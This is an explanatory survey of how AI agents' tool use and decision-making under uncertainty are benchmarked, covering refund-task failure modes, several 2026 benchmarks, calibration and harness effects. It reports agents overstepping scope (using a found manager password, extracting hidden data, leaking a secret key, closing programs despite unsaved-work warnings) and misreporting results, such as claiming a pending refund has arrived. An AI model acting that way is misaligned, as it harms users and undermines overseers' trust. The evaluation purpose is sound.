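An agent can fail to carry out a sound plan because every step requires a tool. A tool is a function, program or screen that the harness lets the agent operate. Tool use involves several abilities. Testers who record only whether the job got done will give credit for steps the agents skipped or got wrong.

### One refund, seven ways to fail

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's AI agent, "Please refund my kettle and tell me when I'll get the money." The kettle cost $40. The shop refunds an item only after its warehouse has received the return, and the kettle has already arrived. The agent is allowed to issue refunds, but it can't see warehouse records and must ask the warehouse staff. After the run, a grader checks the refund table and passes the agent if there is exactly one new refund, for $40, on the right order.

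| Step | What goes wrong | Does the grader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a tool is needed | The agent guesses that refunds take five days instead of looking up the date | No |
| Finding the tool | It picks a tool that issues store credit | Yes |
| Filling in the arguments | It enters $400 | Yes |
| Ordering the calls | It issues the refund, then asks whether the kettle came back | No |
| Reading the result | The tool returns "pending" and the agent says the money has arrived | No |
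| Recovering from an error | The connection drops after the refund goes through, so the agent issues it again | Yes |
| Staying within its permissions | It reads the warehouse records with a manager's password it found in a shared folder | No |

Also checking the agent's messages, as τ-bench does, would expose the false claim about the money and usually the guessed date. The forbidden login appears only in the logs. To catch steps done in the wrong order, testers can add a second version of the task in which the kettle hasn't come back. An agent that pays first will leave a wrong record in that version. Pairing tasks like this is often easier than writing rules about the order of steps, since many sequences are harmless.

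### From a short menu to a searchable catalogue

A model shown a dozen tools can choose partly by elimination. But a company may have thousands of tools, and their descriptions may not fit into the model's input. The harness then shows only the tools that match a search, so the agent has to work out what kind of tool might exist before searching for it.

Earlier benchmarks usually tested either many tools or long tasks. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists ToolLLM (2023) as having more than 1,000 tools but no tasks of ten steps or more, and τ-bench as having long tasks but few tools. Many benchmarks also stated the intermediate goals, allowed only one search, or assumed that every tool worked as described.

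*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes these aids. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which agents can find only by searching. The researchers began with 56 types of information, such as a product's name or the status of a purchase. Each tool takes some of these types as input and returns others. For example, one tool takes a product and a store and returns whether the product is in stock there. A language model proposed the tools, and another removed unreasonable or redundant ones.

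A task gives the agent some types of information, $D_0$, and requests another, $y$. If $D_t$ is the set the agent has after $t$ steps, a successful call to tool $\tau$ gives

$$D_{t+1} = D_t \cup D_{\text{out}}(\tau),$$

where $D_{\text{out}}(\tau)$ is the set of types that the tool returns. The agent can answer once $D_t$ contains $y$. Because the tools have this form, a program can list every sequence of calls that leads from $D_0$ to $y$. Liu and colleagues dropped tasks with no solution and tasks that an agent could solve in fewer than five calls. The values are invented, so a model can't answer from general knowledge.

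On each turn the agent searches, calls a tool or answers, up to a limit of 100 turns. A task takes about 25 turns on average, although the shortest solutions need five to nine calls, so the average depends on how the agents search as well as how long the tasks are.

| Model (June 2026) | Correct answers | Average turns | Invalid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 20 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.1% | 31 | 8.3% |
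| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 58 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 23 | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 19 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.1% | 11 | 51.7% |

Four other Qwen and Llama models scored below 3%. All ten models are older than the flagships released in November, so the failures are more informative than the ranking.

In 72% of GPT-5.4's failed runs, the agent obtained something useful, then made an unhelpful call and made no further progress. For 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. Agents therefore had more trouble choosing the right tool than finding it. They tended to pick tools from their latest searches, but the useful tool had often appeared in an earlier one.

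Liu and colleagues also broke tools on purpose, always leaving at least one route to the answer. An agent looking up a refund's status might get an error message, a wrong value such as "tuna", or the order's status instead. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 52% to about 30% when only one route was left, and to 11% when that route was the longest one. Wrong values without a warning did the most damage. Agents passed them on to a later tool in 42% of cases, but never passed on an error message.

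A benchmark should also report admitted failures separately from wrong answers. GPT-5.4 usually admitted that it couldn't find the answer, although it was told that every task was solvable. Llama 3.3 70B usually gave a wrong value. Both outcomes score zero, but a customer would much rather hear "I don't know" than an invented refund date.

These results come from one domain, with generated tools and a search engine built for the test. A real catalogue has worse documentation and changes over time, which could make the task harder.

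### When the only feedback is "wrong"

In a test by Liu and colleagues, telling agents that they had failed raised most models' scores by less than 5 percentage points. When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times.

Wei and colleagues saw larger gains on their own benchmark, SLATE, but found that the agents weren't really correcting their mistakes. SLATE has 1,000 simulated e-commerce tools and gives the agent a written plan. At each step, the agent decides whether it needs a tool, which one to use, and what arguments to pass. Feedback covers only whether the whole attempt passed. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4, which is now an old model.

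| Method | Right about needing a tool | Right tool | Right final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 85.7% | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| Reflect on the failure and retry | 83.4% | 61.5% | 44.7% |
| Search a tree of alternatives | 87.3% | 63.4% | 36.5% |
| Return to the least certain choice | 87.9% | 68.5% | 54.0% |

Retrying after reflection raised the success rate by 15 points, but the choice of tools got worse. Wei and colleagues infer that the agent was replacing correct choices with wrong ones, and that it succeeded more often mainly because it tried more routes. Their method, in the last row, returns to the step where the model's confidence was lowest and tries another tool, which improved both the success rate and the choice of tools.

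The final results deserve some caution. The methods with several attempts get credit if any attempt succeeds, and the simulator signals when to stop, but an agent working for a shop gets no such signal. Oddly, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, also has the same single-attempt success rate of 29.3%, although it chose the right tool only 30% of the time.

Testers could learn more from failed runs by repeating them and telling the agent which step was wrong. If the agent then succeeds, it can fix its mistakes but not locate them.

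### Calls, commands and screens

PlanBench-XL and SLATE use structured calls, in which the agent gives a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The same refund looks quite different through other interfaces.

| Interface | How the agent refunds the kettle | What this adds to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Structured call | Calls a refund tool with the order number and amount | Choosing from a catalogue; testers can check each argument |
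| Command line | Writes and executes a command or short program that enters the refund | Building an action from parts, with no menu |
| Screen | Opens the orders page, finds the row, clicks "Refund", types 40 and confirms | Seeing, pointing and timing |

Command-line tests used to only require models to translate a sentence into a command, according to *TerminalWorld* (2026). Terminal-Bench instead requires them to complete whole jobs. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, an isolated copy of an operating system, tests and a reference solution. In an example from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, the agent must train a program to classify Yelp reviews. The agent can choose its method, but the program must be smaller than 150 MB and at least 62% accurate on reviews the agent hasn't seen.

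Shaw (2026) published *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, a harder version, on 13 July. Its 74 tasks extend to finance, engineering and science, and the best score at launch was 34.4%, from GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. On 28 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. The gap between first and third is about two of the 66 tasks.

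Scores nearly doubled between the two versions, probably because models improved rather than because the test got easier. GPT-5.6 Terra scored about the same on both, with 20.8% on version 3.0 and 21.5% on version 4.0. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, reached 50.3% on version 4.0 in October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). These scores may still be a poor measure of performance on routine work, since *TerminalWorld* criticises such benchmarks for tasks that often differ from what developers do.

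The most demanding screen-based test here is *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab. It has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by reading the guidelines, finding receipts in an email account, comparing them with bank records and copying personal details from an old claim. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. The developers host copies of 31 websites so that pages stay the same between runs, and a simulated user answers questions if the agent asks. The grader compares the final state with about 27 checkpoints per task. Code decides most of the score, and a model judges the remaining 12%.

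Using a screen is difficult for agents in ways that people hardly notice. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page. The agent sees the close button, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard.

At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of tasks and earning 54.8% of the partial credit. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) repeats Anthropic's figure of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, but we can't compare that figure with either of the others without knowing the scoring rule.

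The gap between Terminal-Bench and *OSWorld 2.0* doesn't prove that screens are harder than command lines, because the tasks differ too. To isolate the effect of the interface, testers would have to set the same tasks through each one. Agents also mix interfaces when they can. On *OSWorld 2.0*, terminal commands made up 25% of actions and clicks 27%. Some benchmarks now mix interfaces deliberately. WeaveBench's 114 tasks, for example, combine screen, command line, code and browser, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

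### Fix the tools or let entrants choose?

A benchmark that gives every model the same tools shows which model uses them best. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) does this with Terminus 2, a simple harness that types into a terminal. On 1 October, the top three models were within two points of one another. Developers need this kind of comparison when they choose a model for their own harness. However, a shared harness can suit one model better than another.

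Letting entrants choose their harness better shows what the best available system can do. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard therefore ranks pairs of model and harness, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex against 78.2% in Terminus 2. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both model and harness on everyday tasks. Five models in one harness scored between 0.61 and 0.82 out of 1. The best model's score fell to 0.77 when the harness no longer divided up the task or checked the final work.

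Letting an agent choose its tools can also change which ability is being tested. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a command line on *OSWorld 2.0*, whereas the main official entries typically use only screen actions. Using the command line is sensible for someone who just wants an expense claim filed, but the resulting score is misleading for someone whose accounting program can be operated only through the screen.

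A state-of-the-art list should use the open results, because its readers want to know what is possible, and should show the fixed-tool result next to them where one exists. Even in an open competition, the tester should fix the permissions. For example, entrants can choose how their agent reads a file, but not which files it may read.

### Recording what the agent wasn't allowed to do

The authorised scope of a task is the set of data, accounts and actions that the agent may use. An agent that leaves this scope may complete the task without using the ability being tested. It may also cause harm that the task's grader doesn't check for.

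*OSWorld 2.0* examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agent extracted hidden data from an application in about 14% of the runs and bypassed the interface that a user would see in about 33%. One agent published a secret access key when it uploaded a project. Another got an unexpected prompt in an office program and repeatedly shut the program down, ignoring warnings about unsaved documents.

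The 33% figure needs careful interpretation, because bypassing a screen is a violation only if somebody has ruled it out, and many users would welcome a faster route. Testers should write down the scope before the first run, tell the agent what it is, and log the files, accounts and network addresses the agent uses. Terminal-Bench 3.0, for example, allows internet access but instructs agents not to look up solutions to the tasks. The team calls this instruction surprisingly effective, but testers can only check whether an agent complied by reading the logs.

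Reports should also count violations separately. AutomationBench-AA, a test of work in simulated business software, counts only objectives that the agent completes without breaking a guardrail, according to Artificial Analysis. An agent therefore can't raise its score by breaking a guardrail, but the score can hide violations in runs that fail anyway. Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks. The first never breaks a guardrail, while the second breaks one in 20 of its successes and 15 of its failures. If successes with violations count as zero, the agents score 60 and 40, and the second agent's 15 failures with violations don't affect its score. Someone deciding whether to give the second agent access to a bank account would want to know about all 35 runs with violations.

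Developers have started to make claims about whether their models stay within scope. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra is more likely to do so than its predecessor. Before including such a claim in a public list, an editor would need to know how often each model stayed within scope, the number of runs and the rule that defined the scope.

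## How should acting under uncertainty be measured?

Even an agent that stays within its authorised scope has to act under uncertainty. The agent organising the conference pays for a venue before it knows how many people will come, follows instructions that leave gaps, and buys lunch from a caterer who wants a higher price. An agent can handle one kind of uncertainty well and another badly, so test designers should state which kinds their test contains.

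| Kind | At the conference | Good behaviour | What a test can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Is the hall free that week? | Look before committing money | Whether the check comes before the payment |
| Unclear instructions | "Book somewhere central" | Ask if a wrong guess would cost more than the question | Questions on clear and unclear versions of one task |
| Chance outcomes | Some people who register won't come | Choose what works best on average and keep a reserve | The quality of the choice, given the odds |
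| Unknown rules | A booking system without a manual | Try cheap, reversible actions first and drop theories that fail | Actions used, compared with people |
| Other parties' aims | A caterer quotes low and adds charges later | Check claims and remember who broke their word | Dealings with a party after evidence against it |
| Late feedback | Advertising affects sales months later | Note what was done and why, then revise | How soon choices change once results arrive |

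Testers are most likely to misjudge an agent's choice when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose an agent books the main speaker on a tight connection that she has a 30% chance of missing, when a safe one would have cost only $20 more. She will arrive in about seven runs out of ten, and the grader will pass the agent in those runs even though it made the same poor choice every time. A tester who built the simulation knows the odds and can use them to grade the choice.

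### Ask or act

Suppose the agent has to pay the venue deposit and isn't sure which of two dates the hosts meant. Paying for the right date is worth 100 points, and paying for the wrong one costs 200. A question to the hosts costs 5 and removes the doubt. If the agent's favourite date is right with probability $p$, paying at once is worth

$$100p - 200(1-p) = 300p - 200,$$

which is 10 points at 70% confidence. Asking first is worth $100 - 5 = 95$. Paying at once is better only if $300p - 200 > 95$, so the agent needs to be more than 98.3% sure. If the question cost 50 points because the hosts were hard to reach, the threshold would be 83%. An agent that asks about everything is therefore also making a mistake.

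Most of the benchmarks described so far score a success as 1 and anything else as 0, and many have nobody to answer the AI system's questions. The table shows how these conditions change the system's best choice.

| Scoring | Guess at 70% | Guess at 10% | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment costs 200, hosts answer | 10 | −170 | 95 | 0 |
| Wrong payment costs nothing, hosts answer | 70 | 10 | 95 | 0 |
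| Wrong payment costs 200, nobody answers | 10 | −170 | −5 | 0 |
| Wrong payment costs nothing, nobody answers | 70 | 10 | −5 | 0 |

When nobody answers and a wrong payment carries a penalty of 200, the agent should stop unless it is more than two-thirds sure. Without the penalty, guessing scores better than stopping at any confidence above zero, so developers who select models by scores that omit it will tend to get models that guess. Even when the hosts answer, dropping the penalty lowers the confidence threshold for acting from 98.3% to 95%.

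Some tests of factual knowledge already penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience has a scale from −100 to +100, and the best model in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Agentic tests need penalties more, since a wrong payment does more damage than a wrong answer in a quiz. The right penalty depends on the job, so testers should publish how often the agent succeeded, did the wrong thing, asked a question, and stopped. Readers can then apply their own penalties.

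### Do agents ask when instructions are incomplete?

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks. One version has complete instructions. In the others, the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do) are either ambiguous or missing. They ran each of five models in each of four harnesses three times per version, for 20,160 runs in all. A run succeeds if the agent completes the intended task and obeys the intended constraints, including any missing from the instructions.

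Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed. Huang and colleagues corrected for this by taking every run in which an agent asked a question and replacing its result with the same system's average on the complete version. The last column shows the estimate.

| Version | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimate with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
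| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The 24-point gain for missing goals means agents asked in at least 24% of those runs, because each run with a question can add at most one success. They asked less often when the goal was ambiguous, presumably because they had a plausible reading to follow. Ambiguous goals are more dangerous, since the user may not notice that the agent chose the wrong reading until the work is finished.

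The zero for missing constraints looks worse than it is, because the grader held agents to rules that nobody had told them, and the environment contained tools that broke those rules. A human contractor would break some of them too. Still, a careful contractor might ask before opening someone's private profile, and the agents hardly ever asked. Even the optimistic estimate, which assumes that an answer would supply everything missing, puts success at 3%.

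How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. In a harness called NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. An entry in a public list recording that a model asks when it is unsure would therefore need to name the harness.

An agent that asks about everything would also have a high rate of asking. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to ask, therefore reports both how often its agent asked about vague instructions (85.6%) and how often it was right about whether to ask across vague and complete instructions (84%). Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often they were right.

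### Do agents know when they will fail?

The rule for asking works only if the agent's confidence means something. An agent is *calibrated* if it completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance, and likewise at other levels. The *Brier score* measures how far its forecasts are from what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability of success on task $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Suppose an agent completes six of ten tasks.

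| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for every task | 0.33 |
| 60% for every task | 0.24 |
| 80% for five tasks (four succeed), 40% for the other five (two succeed) | 0.20 |
| 100% for the six successes, 0% for the four failures | 0 |

The second and third agents are both calibrated, but only the third can tell easier tasks from harder ones. This ability is called discrimination, and a user deciding which tasks to check by hand needs an agent that has it. AUROC measures discrimination separately from calibration, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

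*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each task. A second agent, using the same model, estimated the chance of success before the attempt, partway through, or after seeing the finished fix. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast after seeing the fix | Brier score | AUROC |
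|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.36 | 0.55 |

A forecaster who said "50%" every time would score 0.25 and beat all three. In the venue example, an agent that believed it had a 77% chance would expect to gain 31 points by paying at once. If its real chance were 22%, it would lose 134 points on average.

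Forecasts made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, perhaps because a neat-looking fix is reassuring, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Confidence fell during most GPT and Claude runs, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Telling the second agent to look for bugs lowered its forecasts and brought Claude's Brier score down to 0.26. For GPT, the instruction lowered forecasts equally on good and bad fixes, so it didn't help the agent tell them apart.

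Part of the overconfidence may come from the benchmark. OpenAI later judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken. When a faulty test rejects a correct fix, a forecaster who rightly trusted the fix looks overconfident. This could explain much of the gap for GPT and Claude, but not Gemini's 55-point gap. The models are also about a year old.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts of whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched its results in text-based games. The agent learned to tell earlier in a run which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. These estimates can help a user choose which tasks to delegate, but they can't replace checking the finished work.

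### Unknown rules: ARC-AGI-3

When an agent doesn't know the rules of its environment and has nobody to ask, it has to learn by acting. The main test of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games described in the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player is told that this is a game and the goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what winning looks like. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to work out the rules from how the grid changes. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

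ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt per game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means when it says people can solve 100% of the games. The average person does much worse. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games, and the private games used for official scores are harder.

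The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level,

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $a$ is the agent's number of actions and $h$ is the median number among people who completed the level. This is the form in the official scoring software, as *VISTA* (2026) reports it. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4% and has to stop there. Thinking doesn't count as an action.

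Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent matches the human median on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 47\%,$$

although it completed four levels out of five. A cap prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. Here it would be 10/15, or 67%.

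Counting actions penalises trying things at random, which a pass-or-fail score would not. The human baseline leaves out people who failed the level, as METR's timings do, which makes it stricter. But people earned their bonus for finishing, so they had no financial reason to save actions, which makes it looser. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as its baseline and switched to the median after finding that one lucky early choice could decide a level. Together, this change and raising the limit per level from 100% to 115% added about half a percentage point to scores.

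| Model | When | Official score, semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At launch, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models often saw what a key did but did not infer a general rule, mistook the game for one they knew, or finished a level without learning why they had won. By contrast, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes on objects, rules and planned moves in its own shorthand. In a second harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, Astra scored up to 99.9% and, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% should be compared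 with Astra's 62.7%, not its 99.9%.

The claim that AI can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game was well supported in March but wrong by September. However, this result covers only part of the table at the start of this section. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. They also show the effect of each action immediately and involve no negotiation with suppliers or clients.

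### Late feedback and dishonest clients: YC-Bench

AISI observes that many strategic decisions have consequences that appear slowly and are hard to trace to particular actions. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a test built around this problem, an agent manages a simulated start-up for a year, with $200,000 and eight employees it can't replace. It chooses contracts from a market, assigns staff to them and moves the clock forward. The effects of choosing a client badly may take weeks to appear, whereas a badly chosen price in Vending-Bench affects the next day's sales.

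About a third of the clients are adversarial. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts a job, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount. The agent then almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35% of the fee. The agent is told that some clients are unreliable and can look up each client's record, but no client is labeled as adversarial. Honest clients give easier and better-paid work to an agent that has served them well. Staff salaries rise with every completed job, so an agent that keeps taking poorly paid work eventually can't cover its payroll.

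We can calculate how quickly an agent should become suspicious of a client. Suppose, for illustration, that one in three clients is adversarial, and that jobs fail 20% of the time with honest clients and 95% of the time with adversarial ones. After one failed job, the chance that the client is adversarial rises to about 70%, and after two it is 92%. With these numbers, a good agent should avoid a client after one or two failures if it has others to choose from. It also has to write this down in its page of notes, because the harness otherwise keeps only the last 20 turns of the record.

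He and colleagues ran 12 models on three seeds each. A seed is a number that fixes the randomly generated parts of the simulation, so all models run on the same seed start with the same market and staff.

| Model (April 2026) | Average final funds | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Over $1 million | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 |
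| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 |

Five of the 12 models made a profit on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. Half the models accepted adversarial jobs more often than an agent choosing at random would have. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent's notes never listed a client to avoid.

The notes also helped show where each agent went wrong. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same few commands all year and took 12 adversarial jobs, all of which failed. Sonnet wrote a correct formula for checking whether a job was feasible and a rule to take one job at a time, then accepted four jobs on the next turn without inspecting them. Grok noted that it had a month's money left and did little about it. Even Opus, which usually identified the bad clients by its 25th turn, accepted a job in August from a client it had already blacklisted. Testers can't tell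 from final funds alone whether an agent never noticed a pattern or noticed it and didn't act. They can tell by recording when the agent first notes that a client is unreliable and how many of that client's jobs it accepts afterwards.

### What three seeds can establish

YC-Bench's simulation contains no chance events once a run has started, but results can still vary with the seed and the model's output. Opus averaged about $1.27 million over three seeds but ended one with $750,000, so the other two must have averaged about $1.53 million. Even if those two results were identical, the usual 95% confidence interval for its average would run from about $150,000 to $2.4 million. GLM-5's average was only $60,000 lower, so the results are very weak evidence that Opus does better.

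Because the models share seeds, a tester can also compare them seed by seed, but one of two equally good models will still win all three seeds a quarter of the time. A model that goes bankrupt half the time has a one in eight chance of surviving three runs, so "0 of 3" bankruptcies is weak evidence of safety. Averages are especially unstable for models near bankruptcy. When He and colleagues let agents see 30 past turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's average rose by 123%. It had gone bankrupt in two of its three original runs, so surviving just one more run could produce a jump of that size.

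Running each model on three seeds can reveal very large differences. The top three models had no bankruptcies in nine runs, while the other nine models had 14 in 27. Chance alone would rarely produce such a split, but the comparison is biased in favor of the top three, because they ranked highly partly by avoiding bankruptcy.

More seeds would have been affordable. At the published prices, one run of all 12 models costs about $154, so 30 seeds would cost roughly $4,600. If Opus's results varied as much as they did across the first three seeds, its average over 30 would have a margin of error of about $170,000 either way, small enough to separate it from Gemini 3 Flash but not from GLM-5.

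## What must be reported alongside a score?

An agentic score can change even when the model stays the same, because it also depends on the number of seeds, the harness, the company hosting the model, the budget and the rule for dealing with cheating. The score therefore describes the whole system tested under those conditions, and a report such as "GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%" is incomplete without them.

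### One model, two scores

That 62.7% comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of games whose rules the player has to discover. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses on the semi-private games. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

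| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two figures people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Effort settings also matter when comparing models. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), testers had time to run Opus 5 only at high effort, where it scored 30.2%. The closest comparison is Astra's 54.8%.

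OpenAI and ARC Prize interpret the Astra result differently. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. It had already argued for the adapter's settings in July, using results from GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with these features, so a harness without them understates what customers get.

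ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between models and expects a future AGI to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both results and labels each one.

Both readings are reasonable, and they differ in the same way as fixed-tool and open results. The 62.7% score is for comparing models, while the 99.9% score shows that an existing system can learn these games. The higher score is legitimate because the adapter adds memory but no knowledge of the games.

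A harness built with knowledge of the test tasks can greatly raise a system's score on them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a hand-made harness in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. On the public games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 5.2% for a general-purpose harness and 95.3% for one into which ARC Prize deliberately built as much human insight as it could. Anyone reporting a score should therefore say whether the harness's designers had seen the tasks.

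### The harness and the host

The research organisation Epoch AI found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The top ten agents on the benchmark's leaderboard were within 3.6 points of one another, so changing the harness could easily reorder them. The Center for AI Safety avoids this by running every model in the same harness, Terminus 2, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

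When several companies host the same open model, its score can depend heavily on which host is used. Epoch AI tested this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, by changing only the host. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. One ignored the effort setting, so a model performed the same at all three levels.

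Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, which it normally avoids doing on its own leaderboard. Part of the 40-point gap therefore comes from failed requests. Counting them as wrong was a sensible way to study hosts, but a reader who saw only the scores would blame the model. Hosts were also worse at serving new models, which editors most want to add to a list.

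GPQA-Diamond isn't agentic, and there is less evidence about agents. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one, though it has a reason to recommend its own.

Technical problems can also reduce the number of tasks in a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, and Epoch AI uses 484 for its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If a model solves 334 of 477 tasks, its score is 70%. On the full 500, its score could be between 66.8%, if it failed all the missing tasks, and 71.4%, if it solved them all. Reporting the number of tasks lets readers work out this range.

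### Succeeding once or every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Two other measures do. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. To estimate them for one task, a tester runs the agent $n$ times, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the successes, $c$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

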